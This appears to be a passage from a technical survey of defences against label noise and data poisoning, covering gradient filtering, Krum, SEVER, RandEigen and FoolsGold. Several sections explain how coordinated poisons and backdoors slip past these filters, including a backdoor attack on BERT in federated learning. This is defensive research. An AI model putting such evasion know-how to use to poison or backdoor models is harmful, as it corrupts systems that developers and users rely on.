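The largest gain is 18.2 points in the paper's abstract, 18.4 in the text and 19 in the results table. Crowdworkers tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are less scattered than symmetric noise. GAF gained 9.3 points on their labels and 15 on CIFAR-100 at a similar noise rate, though the two experiments also used different networks.

### Rejecting updates, not examples

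All these runs used only two batches per step, and each batch had 100 images in the results above. GAF therefore makes a single comparison and uses either all 200 images or none, so it cannot remove a mislabelled image and keep the rest. It also cannot pick out batches that are much cleaner than others, because at 60% noise nearly every batch of 100 has between 50 and 70 wrong labels.

In the toy model, this filtering barely cleans the data. With 40% wrong labels and batches of 100, the average gradients of two batches typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a cosine-distance threshold of 0.97 accepts a little over half of the pairs. The accepted batches contain slightly fewer mistakes than the rejected ones, but about 38% of their labels are still wrong, compared with about 15% after AGRA's test on single examples.

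So the accuracy gains probably come from when GAF skips updates. Gradients agree less late in training, when updates mostly memorise individual examples. Chaubard and colleagues saw the cosine distance approach 1 late in ordinary training, and at times reach 1.6 on CIFAR-100N-Fine. GAF skips most of these updates, so it acts as a kind of automatic early stopping. The training accuracy on the crowdworkers' labels fits this explanation. Ordinary training reached 100% within 150,000 iterations, whereas GAF was at 59.6% after 600,000, almost exactly the share of correct labels (59.8%). Chatterjee's winsorized gradient descent stopped at a similar point on MNIST.

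If this is right, the obvious comparison is with ordinary training that stops early, but the experiments compare GAF only with plain averaging. The 52.1% for plain averaging is where the network settled after memorising the labels, and it might have scored higher earlier in training. The experiments also omit co-teaching and other established methods for noisy labels.

The threshold also needs tuning. Chaubard and colleagues searched between 0.95 and 1.05 in each experiment, presumably using the same validation accuracy they report. The best value was 1 without noise and 0.97 with it, and on CIFAR-100N-Fine it fell to 0.95 with larger batches. Above 0.97, much of the benefit on noisy labels disappeared. These thresholds are close together, and someone with unknown label noise would need some correctly labelled data to choose between them.

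They also claim that GAF saves up to an order of magnitude of computation, because it works best with small batches. But the GPUs still have to compute the gradients for updates that GAF rejects, and on CIFAR-100N-Fine GAF was still slowly improving after 500,000 iterations.

With more than two batches, the result depends on which gradient comes first. Suppose three batches have gradients (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.02), and τ is 0.97. If GAF starts with (1, 0), it adds (1, 0.02), rejects (0, 1) and makes an update. If it starts with (0, 1), it rejects both of the others and skips the update, although two of the three batches agree almost perfectly. Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting a sum from each gradient in turn, then using the sum with the most agreement. Their experiments don't show how much the problem matters, because they used two batches, which give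 the same result in either order.

### Clipped mean, geometric median and Krum

The other approach keeps all the gradients but limits how far any of them can move the average. Much of this work comes from distributed training, where separate machines send gradients to a server and some may be faulty or malicious. Researchers call a machine that may send anything "Byzantine". The same methods work for gradients of batches or single examples on one computer.

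A clipped mean shortens any vector longer than a limit C to length C, keeping its direction, and then averages all the vectors. With n vectors, each contributes at most C/n to the average. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. It resembles the medoid from the previous section, but it doesn't have to be one of the vectors.

The gradients (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0) average to (2.25, 0). Adding an outlier, (−20, 0), changes the average to (−2.2, 0), so gradient descent would move the parameters the wrong way.

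Clipping with C = 3 leaves the first four vectors unchanged and shortens the outlier to (−3, 0). The vectors then sum to (6, 0), so the clipped mean is (1.2, 0). It points in the right direction but is only about half as long as it should be.

The geometric median is the point where the pulls balance if every vector pulls the estimate towards itself with the same force, regardless of distance. At (2, 0), the pulls from (2, 1) and (2, −1) cancel, and so do those from (3, 0) and the outlier. The geometric median is therefore (2, 0), with a total distance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 22 = 25. Moving the outlier to (−2000, 0) would not change the median.

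Krum, from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), selects one of the n vectors. The user specifies f, the number of vectors that may be bad. For each vector, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and it returns the vector with the lowest total. With n = 5 and f = 1, it uses two neighbours. The total is 2 for (2, 0), 3 for each of the other good vectors and 969 for the outlier, so Krum returns (2, 0).

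Krum's score ignores distant vectors because two bad vectors could otherwise work together to get one of them selected. One would lie far away and pull the overall average towards itself. The other would sit at that average and be selected, because the average always has the smallest total squared distance to the whole set.

Krum uses only one vector, so it loses the main benefit of averaging, which is that noise cancels. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = 4 in the example, it returns (2.25, 0), the average of the good vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) notes that several studies test MultiKrum but not Krum.

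Krum's original guarantee holds only when the noise in the gradients is small. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) shows that with five vectors, one of them bad, the squared length of the true gradient must be more than 18 times the variance of each good vector. In the toy model with correct labels, the noise in a single example has 100 times the squared length of the signal, so each of the five vectors must average more than 1,800 examples. With 20 vectors, four of them bad, the minimum rises to about 9,100. The guarantee is therefore no use for comparing single examples. For a slight variant of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a different bound that holds whenever fewer than half of the vectors are bad. It limits how far the output can be from the average of the good vectors, as a multiple of their variance. The multiple is 8 when four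 of 20 vectors are bad and 33 when nine are.

Two other results concern Krum's restriction to returning one of its inputs. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers corruption that affects different entries of different vectors, so every vector may be partly wrong. No rule that returns one of its inputs can then be safe, but a median taken separately for each entry can be. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that Krum's error relative to the geometric median is unbounded even when all the vectors are good. The proof divides Krum's distance from the median by zero, so it shows that Krum can miss the median but not that it misses by much.

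### SEVER and the main direction of variation

The clipped mean and the geometric median limit the influence of a bad vector without identifying it. In *Sever* (2018), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues present SEVER, a method that looks for the bad examples and removes them. They reason that corrupted examples can change a trained model substantially only if their gradients are long and point in a common direction. Such gradients make the full set of gradients vary unusually widely along that direction, and the defender can use this variation to find the corrupted examples.

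SEVER first trains a model on all the data. It then computes each example's gradient at the final parameters, subtracts the average gradient, and finds the direction along which these centered gradients vary most (the top singular vector of their matrix). An example's score is the square of its centered gradient's component along this direction. SEVER draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, removes every example that scores above it, and retrains. It repeats this until the scores sum to less than a threshold.

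In the toy model, SEVER works even at the balance point, where agreement with the average fails. With 10% wrong labels, each correct example pushes the weights by 0.1 along μ, and each wrong one pushes them by 0.9 the other way. Their scores are about 0.01 and 0.81. The average squared push is 0.09 along μ but about 0.0009 along any other direction, so SEVER would find μ easily. The scores are closer with 40% wrong labels, at 0.16 and 0.36, and are equal with 50%.

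CRUST and EPIC are designed to detect examples with isolated gradients, whereas SEVER is designed to detect a minority whose gradients deviate from the average in a shared direction. SEVER squares the component, so the score doesn't show which side of the average an example lies on. A small group of unusual but correct examples may also score as highly as a group of mistakes.

SEVER's guarantee holds even if a share ε of the examples, including their inputs, is corrupted arbitrarily. It assumes that the good examples' gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which the gradient of the true loss is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus the error of the underlying training method. For convex problems, whose loss has no local minima other than the best one, this also bounds the excess loss. The bound does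 not grow with the number of parameters, but the number of examples needed does. The theorem does not give the constant or a largest permitted ε, and the bound is informative only if ε is small.

On the Enron spam emails with 1% corrupted examples, SEVER's test error was 7.4% (7.3% in the paper's introduction), compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other ways of removing outliers and 3% on clean data. On a drug-design task with 10% corrupted examples, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data. Diakonikolas and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding that coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than the real data once the model has trained on them. The small-loss rule would keep such outliers and discard good examples.

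SEVER needs every example's gradient at the same time. For 60,000 examples and a network with a million parameters, that is 60 billion numbers, or 240 gigabytes at four bytes each.

### Removing the longest gradients

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* with a simpler filter that ignores gradient direction. In each batch, it drops the examples with the largest errors, measured by the length of p − y, and averages the gradients of the rest. The user chooses what share to drop, ideally the share of wrong labels. The filter needs only the model's output, so it works for networks of any size.

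The filter is designed for data whose inputs are correct but whose labels may be wrong. In a model with one output, a wrong label then only multiplies the gradient by some number. Liu and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are unlikely to change the gradient's direction systematically. The toy model is a counterexample, because all its mislabelled examples push towards −μ. But their guarantee doesn't depend on this claim, only on the fact that, after filtering, no remaining corrupted gradient is longer than the longest correct one.

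Let k be the length of the longest correct error, and let C limit how strongly the parameters affect the output. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, their lemma implies that the filtered average differs from the average on correct labels by at most 4εCk. The correct average can be as long as Ck but no longer. At ε = 25%, the bound also reaches Ck, so it no longer guarantees even the right general direction, although the theory formally covers any share below 50%. For small ε, this bound is better than SEVER's because it is proportional to ε rather than √ε.

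With more than two classes, ranking examples by error length can differ from ranking them by loss. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model gives one image's labelled class a probability of 0.28 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. For another image, it gives the labelled class 0.30 but some other class 0.34. The first image has a slightly higher loss, but the second has a longer error. The second image's label is more suspicious because the model gives a specific other class a higher probability than the labelled one.

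The difference matters most for pair noise. Liu and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise. Test accuracy was 48.1% with ordinary training, 59.0% when they dropped the examples with the highest loss, and 71.4% when they dropped those with the longest errors. With 50% symmetric noise, dropping by loss gave 72.2% and dropping by error length gave 74.2%. A version that trains two networks, each choosing examples for the other, did slightly better, with 73.8% on the pair noise. Overestimating the noise rate by ten points raised its accuracy on pair noise to 79.4%, but the same overestimate lowered its accuracy by more than five points with 70% symmetric noise.

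They also tested the clipped mean on a task where the model predicts the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth in photographs of faces. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The table shows results with 40% of the training targets corrupted.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Clip the average | Clip each gradient, then average | Drop the longest gradients |
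|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets with reversed sign | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Uniform random targets | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Targets from a random linear model | −32.2 | −32.8 | −1.6 | 0.86 |

Clipping after averaging had hardly any effect, because the bad gradients had already set the average's direction. Clipping each gradient before averaging helped a lot, but it failed when the false targets all followed one linear rule, because the model could then learn a consistent pattern from the corrupted examples. Dropping the longest gradients worked in all three cases.

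### Clipping as a defence against poisoning

Poisoned examples with long gradients would be good candidates for clipping. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured the gradients of poisoned examples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. In one test they blended pictures of coats into 100 pictures labelled "dress". The gradients of these poisoned examples were longer than the gradients of clean examples and had a negative cosine with them.

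In another test, they added a white square to 1% of the pictures, labelled these "coat" and retrained a network that had already learned the clean data. The poisoned and clean gradients differed clearly at first, but by the end the poisoned ones were short and their cosine with the clean ones was near zero. The network had learned the backdoor as an additional feature that hardly conflicted with anything else. A test based on opposition to clean gradients would therefore have to detect such a backdoor early in training.

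Hong and colleagues propose "gradient shaping", meaning any defence that limits the length of gradients and reduces their differences in direction. They tested it using differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise, without requiring settings that would give real privacy. It helped against crude attacks. When the number of examples with randomly flipped labels was 40% of the number of clean examples, a logistic regression lost 2.8% of its accuracy under ordinary training and 1.1% with clipping. When an attacker used a single poisoned example to change the prediction for one chosen input, clipping lowered the success rate from 47% to 9% on a dataset of shopping records. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 50% to 21%, but the network lost almost half its accuracy. Adding noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

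The defence failed against a stronger attack meant to lower overall accuracy. Accuracy fell by 17.8% under ordinary training and by 21.7% with one of the tighter clipping limits. The attack used 4,320 poisons, of which 3,970 were copies of a single picture and the rest were copies of two others. Hong and colleagues consider such an attack unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would find it. Still, it shows that a limit on each gradient does not limit the sum of thousands of identical ones.

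The same weakness appeared with far fewer poisons. When the attacker could use several poisons against one input, the attack on logistic regression succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit. Clipping only raised the average number of poisons needed, from about one to about five. Adding enough noise to lower the success rate to 7% reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters.

### A faster filter for each training step

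Filtering by the main direction of variation can in principle deal with repeated poisons, because their common direction makes them detectable. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of filter fast enough to use at every training step. Its method, RandEigen, first compresses each gradient from d entries to a multiple of log d, using a random projection that approximately preserves lengths. Finding the main direction then takes little time. RandEigen next removes vectors at random, with a probability proportional to their distance from the average along that direction, and repeats the procedure with the rest.

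Earlier filters of this type stopped when the variation fell below a threshold that the defender had to estimate from clean gradients. RandEigen usually stops when the variation along the main direction no longer changes between rounds. It therefore needs no clean data, but the user must supply an upper limit on the share of corrupted vectors.

The theory assumes that the corrupt share of the vectors, ε, is less than one twelfth, or about 8%. The expected error is then at most √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the standard deviation of the clean vectors in their most variable direction. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but it is loose, at 116 standard deviations for ε = 1/12 and about 900 for ε = 1%. A smaller share of corrupt vectors should not do more harm, so the increase is presumably an artefact of the proof.

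The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. Most of them simulate federated learning, in which many participants compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server. When 20% of the participants were malicious, RandEigen lowered the success rate of a backdoor attack on BERT from 100% to 6.6%. HiDRA, an attack designed to defeat earlier filters, lowered a digit classifier's accuracy to about 10% with two of those filters, but accuracy stayed at 93.4% with RandEigen. RandEigen also took about two seconds per step, compared with more than thirty for the others. It remained effective until about a third of the participants were malicious.

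Lee and colleagues also tested two attacks on centralised training, where the attacker controls some of the data but not the gradients. They used the MNIST digits and poisoned less than 5% of the data. RandEigen lowered the success rate of gradient matching, the attack that EPIC faced on CIFAR-10, from 87.0% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.1%. It lowered the success rate of an attack on one subgroup of the data from 93.0% to 3.1%. In both cases the poisoned gradients were clear outliers along the main direction in the first training step. MNIST is an easy dataset, and poisoned gradients may not stand out as clearly on harder images. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack might succeed without shifting the average much at any single step, and RandEigen offers no guarantee against such an attack.

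## When the corrupted examples agree with one another

All the methods described so far compute their reference gradient from the training data. Scattered mistakes hardly affect it, because their gradients mostly cancel. But when corrupted examples push in a shared direction, their gradients accumulate in the reference, so these methods are partly comparing the corrupted examples with themselves.

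### How a small group raises its own score

In the toy model, very few examples are enough for this. With the weights at zero, the push of a correct example has a length of about 10, but its component along the signal μ is only 1. The rest is noise, which differs between examples and disappears from the average of a large dataset. Now suppose that a share π of the examples are corrupted and all push in one direction v, at right angles to μ and with the usual length of 10. The average push is then

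(1 − π)μ + 10πv.

For a correct example, only the component along μ contributes to the expected dot product with the average, which is 1 − π. For a corrupted example, the whole length contributes, so the dot product is 10 × 10π = 100π.

| Corrupted share | Average along μ | Average along v | Score of a correct example | Score of a corrupted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
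| 1% | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5.0 |

At 1%, clean and corrupted examples score about the same, and at 2% the corrupted ones score twice as high. Switching to cosine similarity doesn't change this, because all the gradients have about the same length.

Real corrupted gradients rarely coincide exactly, as they do in this illustration. If their cosine with one another is 0.5 instead of 1, their score halves, and they must make up 2% of the data to match the score of correct examples. The corrupted gradients can also oppose the signal. Suppose each has a component of −1 along μ, like an ordinary mislabelled example. Its score is then 101π − 1. At 2% of the data, this is 1.02, compared with 0.96 for a correct example and about −0.96 for a mislabelled example outside the group.

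AGRA's small comparison batches give some accidental protection. With 1% of the data in the perpendicular group, a batch of 32 contains no member of that group 72% of the time. The dot product is then pure noise, and AGRA keeps a corrupted example half the time. Overall, it keeps about 64% of them. With a batch of 512, it keeps nearly all of them, so larger batches, which reduce chance errors when the noise is scattered, make things worse here.

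### Why medoid methods keep the group

CRUST and EPIC judge examples by their neighbours instead of by the overall average, so corrupted examples with similar gradients can protect one another from removal. In the earlier case of seven gradients, P = (−3, 3) and Q = (3, −4) were outliers. Suppose an eighth example has the same gradient as P. With three medoids, the clusters now have five, two and one members. EPIC removes only Q, because the two examples at P share a cluster, and CRUST trains on P with a weight of 2. In a large dataset, the greedy search would also find such a group early, because a medoid inside a tight group of 100 examples removes 100 distances at once. EPIC therefore depends on the claim that effective poisons are far from one another.

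*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) similarly argues that any subset chosen to cover the whole dataset is more likely to include poisoned examples. Its evidence comes from k-Center Greedy, not medoids. k-Center Greedy chooses examples so that no other example is far from a chosen one.

Zhao and Wressnegger's own defence relies on how quickly a network learns backdoor examples. These examples all contain the same association, so the network soon becomes confident about them. The defence measures the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_c log p_c, which is high when the model is uncertain. Zhao and Wressnegger rescale the entropy to run from 0 to 1 in each epoch, average it over many epochs and keep the examples with the highest values. An extra step between epochs makes the model even less certain about the examples it already finds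 uncertain, which widens the entropy gap between them and the rest. They then train a new model on the examples they kept.

On CIFAR-10, with a pattern blended into 5% of the images, the share of poisoned images in the chosen subset varied widely when selection used the entropy from a single epoch. The problem got worse late in training, when the network was confident about clean images too. With entropy accumulated over epochs, the share was close to zero.

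This rule is nearly the reverse of the small-loss rule and is unsuited to ordinary label noise. A network's confidence rises slowly on mislabelled examples, so the rule would tend to keep them.

### Poisons within the normal range

Outlier filters have the same difficulty with coordinated groups. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five of them on linear classifiers. Two discard examples far from the centre of their class, one measuring distance in every direction and the other only along the line between the two class centres. A third discards examples with a high loss, a fourth those outside the data's main directions of variation, and a fifth those far from their nearest neighbours. Even with these filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on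 IMDb reviews, while older attacks that didn't account for filters failed.

The filters use inputs and losses, which for these classifiers is close to using gradients. The loss is max(0, 1 − y w·x), so an example with nonzero loss has the gradient −yx. For two such examples of the same class, the distance between their gradients equals the distance between their inputs.

Koh and colleagues explain the failures by how strongly a filter reacts to a few points. A nearest-neighbour filter reacts strongly, so it accepts a handful of points that are close together, however far they are from everything else. A filter based on class centres is harder to influence, but it still accepts every example within its limit, and enough poisoned examples inside that limit can move the model a long way. They also prove that an attacker targeting a two-class logistic regression can make her examples agree, using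 just two distinct points, without making the attack less effective.

Like the outliers SEVER looks for, the poisoned examples don't necessarily have a high loss under the model trained on them. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as those from natural noise. They assume a strong attacker who knows the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. They also leave out human inspection, which might well catch a cluster of odd examples.

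Corrupted gradients can also agree with one another while staying close to the correct ones. In the toy model, each correct gradient is 10 from the average of the correct gradients, and any two are about 14 apart. A corrupted gradient displaced from that average by 5 is about 11 from each correct one, so it looks more typical than they do, even though the displacement is five times as long as the signal.

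*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shows this weakness in training split across many machines, each of which sends an update to a server. When a fifth of the machines sent updates within the normal range of variation but shifted in the same direction, a CIFAR-10 network lost 66% of its accuracy with Krum. It lost 52% with Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean, and 45% with the trimmed mean alone, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. It lost 28% with the ordinary average, less than with any of the three robust methods.

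The same pattern appeared when 12 of 51 machines tried to plant a backdoor. The table gives the network's accuracy on normal images and the share of images with the trigger that it misclassified in the way the attacker wanted.

| Aggregation | MNIST backdoor | CIFAR-10 backdoor | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Ordinary average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
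| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |

The ordinary average does better because it dilutes the corrupted updates with all the honest ones, whereas Krum may select a corrupted update and use nothing else. But ordinary averaging isn't a safe alternative, because a single extreme update can ruin it. With a stronger version of the same attack, the backdoor on MNIST succeeded every time under ordinary averaging as well. These results also assume that corrupted machines can send any update at all. An attacker who can only poison training examples has less freedom, because each gradient must come from some input and label.

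Regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, has the same problem. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) varied how much damage an attack gives up to be harder to detect. They tested SEVER; TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the examples with the lowest loss; and the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. The data covered loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. The attacker did not know which defence the model used. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences left the model with a larger test error than having no defence.

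That comparison is a little unfair to the defences. The stealthiest attacks also do the least damage, so a filter that throws out good data will easily do more harm than the attack. It is more telling that the filters tended to work when a small share of the data was poisoned and to fail when the share was large. In one synthetic example, TRIM broke down once about 24% of the data was poisoned, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of examples to remove. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that by then the poisoned examples have shifted the model so far towards them that the good examples have the larger errors. In the toy model, too, the reference ends up agreeing with the corrupted group.

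The paper's own filter, BayesClean, fits a model that gives a range for each prediction, then rejects examples that fall outside their range. Poisoned data widens the range, so the filter needs no estimate of how many examples to reject. It did better than most of the other defences once more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. A method that uses a small trusted set also did well, except on house prices. Neural networks were harder to protect than linear models with every defence.

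### Hoang's theorem on model size

In the toy model, a coordinated group has an advantage because only a small part of each correct gradient points in a useful direction. That part usually shrinks as the number of parameters grows. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) formalizes this in a theorem about linear and logistic regression trained with the geometric median or the clipped mean. Hoang proves that a minority can still hold the model at any chosen parameter values, even though both rules limit the minority's pull.

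Let the model have D parameters, and let the training data contain H honest and P poisoned examples. The honest feature vectors are independent and isotropic, which means that no direction is more likely than any other. Assume also that

- D ≥ 1,024,
- H ≥ 6,272 · D ln D,
- D ≥ 169 · H²/P².

For any target model α, with probability at least 1 − 2/D over the honest data, there is a set of P poisoned examples that makes the robust gradient at α exactly zero. Gradient descent that reaches α therefore stays there. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach α from every starting point. It holds however the honest examples are labelled, so cleaner honest labels do not protect against the poisoning.

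The argument is easiest to follow for the geometric median, where every gradient pulls with a force of 1. If all P poisoned examples fit α perfectly, their gradients at α are zero. These gradients hold the median at zero as long as the combined pull of the honest gradients is at most P.

That combined force is weak in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√D, so they are nearly perpendicular. Each honest gradient is parallel to its own feature vector, which points in a random direction, so it is nearly perpendicular to the other honest gradients and to the direction the model should move. Hoang proves that the average pull of an honest example has a length of at most 12/√D. All H of them together pull with a force of at most 12H/√D, plus random variation that the condition on H keeps below H/√D. The total is therefore at most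 13H/√D, which is no greater than P when D ≥ 169H²/P².

With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, the limit is 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million parameters. But the condition on H then requires about 150 billion honest examples. For smaller datasets, Hoang instead requires P to be at least 728√(H ln D). With a million honest examples and 1.7 million parameters, that is about 2.8 million poisoned ones. The poisoned examples would then outnumber the honest ones, and a result about that case adds nothing new, so the theorem has no practical use for datasets of that size.

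However, the proof's constants are very conservative, so the real limit may be much lower. In linear regression without label noise, we can calculate the average honest pull directly, and it is about 0.8/√D instead of 12/√D. With a million honest examples and 10,000 poisoned ones, the combined honest pull falls below 10,000 at roughly 6,400 parameters.

Real data isn't isotropic, and this can help the defender. In the toy model with 10,000 dimensions, a tenth of each correct gradient's length lies along the shared signal, so one poisoned example for every ten correct ones would hold the weights at zero. If the same signal came with a million noisy dimensions, one for every hundred would be enough. Adding parameters that carry little signal is what weakens the correct examples.

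The obvious defence is to use fewer parameters. Hoang tried this with 5,000 synthetic examples, training on only the first d features. As d grew, the error first fell, because the model could express more, and then rose, because the poisoned examples could distort the model in more directions. The best d was smaller when there were more poisoned examples. In linear regression with a trimmed mean, two poisoned examples among 5,002 were enough to do serious harm.

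The experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST had a similar design. Hoang replaced the 784 pixels of each image with d random features and trained a linear classifier with 10d parameters on them. Each feature was a random weighted sum of the pixels passed through a sigmoid function. Every batch of 1,000 images contained poisoned gradients, but never more than 1%. On both datasets the validation loss again fell and then rose as d increased, and the largest models did very badly.

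These experiments support the general idea more than the theorem. They used the trimmed mean and, on the synthetic data, also a median taken separately for each parameter, but the theorem covers neither. Hoang also inserted harmful gradients directly instead of poisoned examples. The two are equivalent for a linear model if the attacker can choose features freely, because she can then construct an example that produces any given gradient. She can't choose features freely with real images, because pixel values have limits.

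Hoang offers only an informal argument for neural networks. In a classifier with C classes, an input can have only C different gradients, one for each label. If these gradients lie in a random C-dimensional part of the parameter space, an honest example's gradient is still nearly perpendicular to any given direction. This suggests that the danger begins when D reaches about C · H²/P², ignoring logarithmic factors. Hoang acknowledges two gaps in the argument: there may be no input that produces the gradient an attacker needs, and the gradients of a real network don't point in random directions. He expects the danger to begin at larger values of D in practice. His paper still concludes that models in highly adversarial settings should not exceed billions of parameters, which is a strong conclusion given those gaps.

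Many of the methods above compare only last-layer gradients. This reduces the number of dimensions in which the defender looks for poisoned examples, but it is not a form of this defence, because training still changes all the parameters.

### One faulty rule, many identical mistakes

Mislabeled examples can agree with one another even without an attacker. For example, a rule that labels every comment containing "subscribe" as spam will mislabel comments like that of a viewer who says she just subscribed because she loved the song. These mislabeled comments strengthen the link between "subscribe" and spam, as do the real spam comments that contain the word. Unless another rule overrules this one, no comment in the training data weakens that link.

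We can add such a rule to the toy model. Suppose the rule mislabels 10% of the examples, and these share a feature that adds κv to their push, where v is a unit vector at right angles to μ. Each mislabelled example then pushes by −μ + κv plus noise, and the average push is 0.8μ + 0.1κv. A correct example scores 0.8, and a mislabelled one scores −0.8 + 0.1κ².

| Length of the shared feature (κ) | Score of a mislabelled example | Score of a correct example |
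|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without a shared feature, the sign test clearly separates mislabelled examples from correct ones. At κ = 3, the mislabelled examples pass it more than half the time, although the shared feature accounts for less than a tenth of the squared length of their gradients. At κ = 4, they score as well as correct ones. This calculation leaves out genuine spam that contains the word. Including it would raise the scores of the mislabelled comments further.

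This may partly explain why AGRA gained less on the Hausa texts, whose labels all came from keyword rules, than on the SMS messages.

Other shared causes have the same effect. Baruch and colleagues mention that a machine may send a wrong update because of a numerical error or a communication fault. If several machines run the same faulty software, their errors may well agree. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that many sensors come from a few suppliers and so share weaknesses. They are concerned about an attacker who exploits one weakness in many devices, but a calibration error in one model of sensor would also give thousands of readings the same bias.

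Shared mistakes are easier to find than poisoning because nobody has tried to hide them. Someone who looks for tight clusters of gradients and reads a few examples from each should soon notice the "subscribe" comments.

Combining gradients by source before comparing them can also help. Hoang suggests this as a protection against poisoning. Each source contributes one gradient, however many examples it supplies, so an attacker would have to control many sources instead of many examples. If the source is the labelling rule, a rule that matches thousands of comments counts only once. But this requires a record of where each label came from, and it fails if most of the rules share the same mistake.

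### Distrusting gradients that are too similar

If coordinated examples agree too much, strong agreement could itself be a reason for suspicion. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold, a defence built on this idea. It is designed for federated learning, where many contributors train on their own data and send updates to a server. One attacker may run many of the contributors' accounts, known as sybils.

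Two accounts with the same mislabelled data can be enough to corrupt a model. In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, ten honest contributors each held the images of a single MNIST digit. When they added one account that held images of 1s labelled as 7s, the trained model misclassified 36% of 1s as 7s. With two such accounts, it misclassified 96%, because only one honest contributor had correctly labelled 1s.

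FoolsGold gives each contributor a weight, in five steps:

1. Add up all the updates that each contributor has sent so far.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, using the parameters of the last layer and giving more weight to those that matter most for the predictions.
3. Find each contributor's highest similarity to anyone else. If A's highest value is lower than B's, reduce the similarity that counts against A by the ratio of the two values. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
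4. Subtract each contributor's highest remaining similarity from 1 to get a weight, and scale the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. Replace each weight α with ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. Weights below about 0.38 become 0, and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

Suppose two sybils have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and an honest contributor has a cosine of 0.3 with both. Pardoning reduces the honest contributor's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.1, which gives it a weight of 0.9. The sybils each get a weight of 0.1. After the last two steps, the honest contributor has a weight of 1 and each sybil has a weight of 0.

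FoolsGold doesn't require an honest majority. It prevented the attack on MNIST even with 990 sybils and only ten honest contributors. In the same paper, MultiKrum failed once more than a third of the contributors were sybils. It also removed honest contributors when their data differed, because their updates varied more than the sybils' did. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, whose updates resemble no one else's, and Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with another defence. An attacker who knows the rule can also make her accounts' updates differ. Fung and colleagues expect this to make the updates less effective in general, though they acknowledge that some ways of varying them would weaken the attack only slightly.

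The method penalizes honest contributors who resemble each other more than the other contributors do. Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients, so that their updates have a cosine of 0.8, while no other pair has a cosine above 0.1. Pardoning doesn't help either hospital, because their highest similarities are equal. Each gets a weight of about 0.2, which the last step turns into 0, so neither hospital's updates affect the model. If every pair had a cosine of 0.8, the scaling in step 4 would restore all the weights to 1.

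Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between contributors' data from none to complete, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in every combination. The honest contributors in those tests all had the same degree of overlap, which is the case where scaling protects them. In a test on network-intrusion data, FoolsGold mistook an honest contributor for the attacker's accomplice, and the model became worse at recognising that contributor's class. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) warns that honest contributors with similar update histories may cause more false alarms, which the pardoning step is meant to reduce. Baruch and colleagues say the idea relies heavily on contributors having different kinds of data. If one owner splits a single dataset at random across many machines, honest updates resemble one another too.

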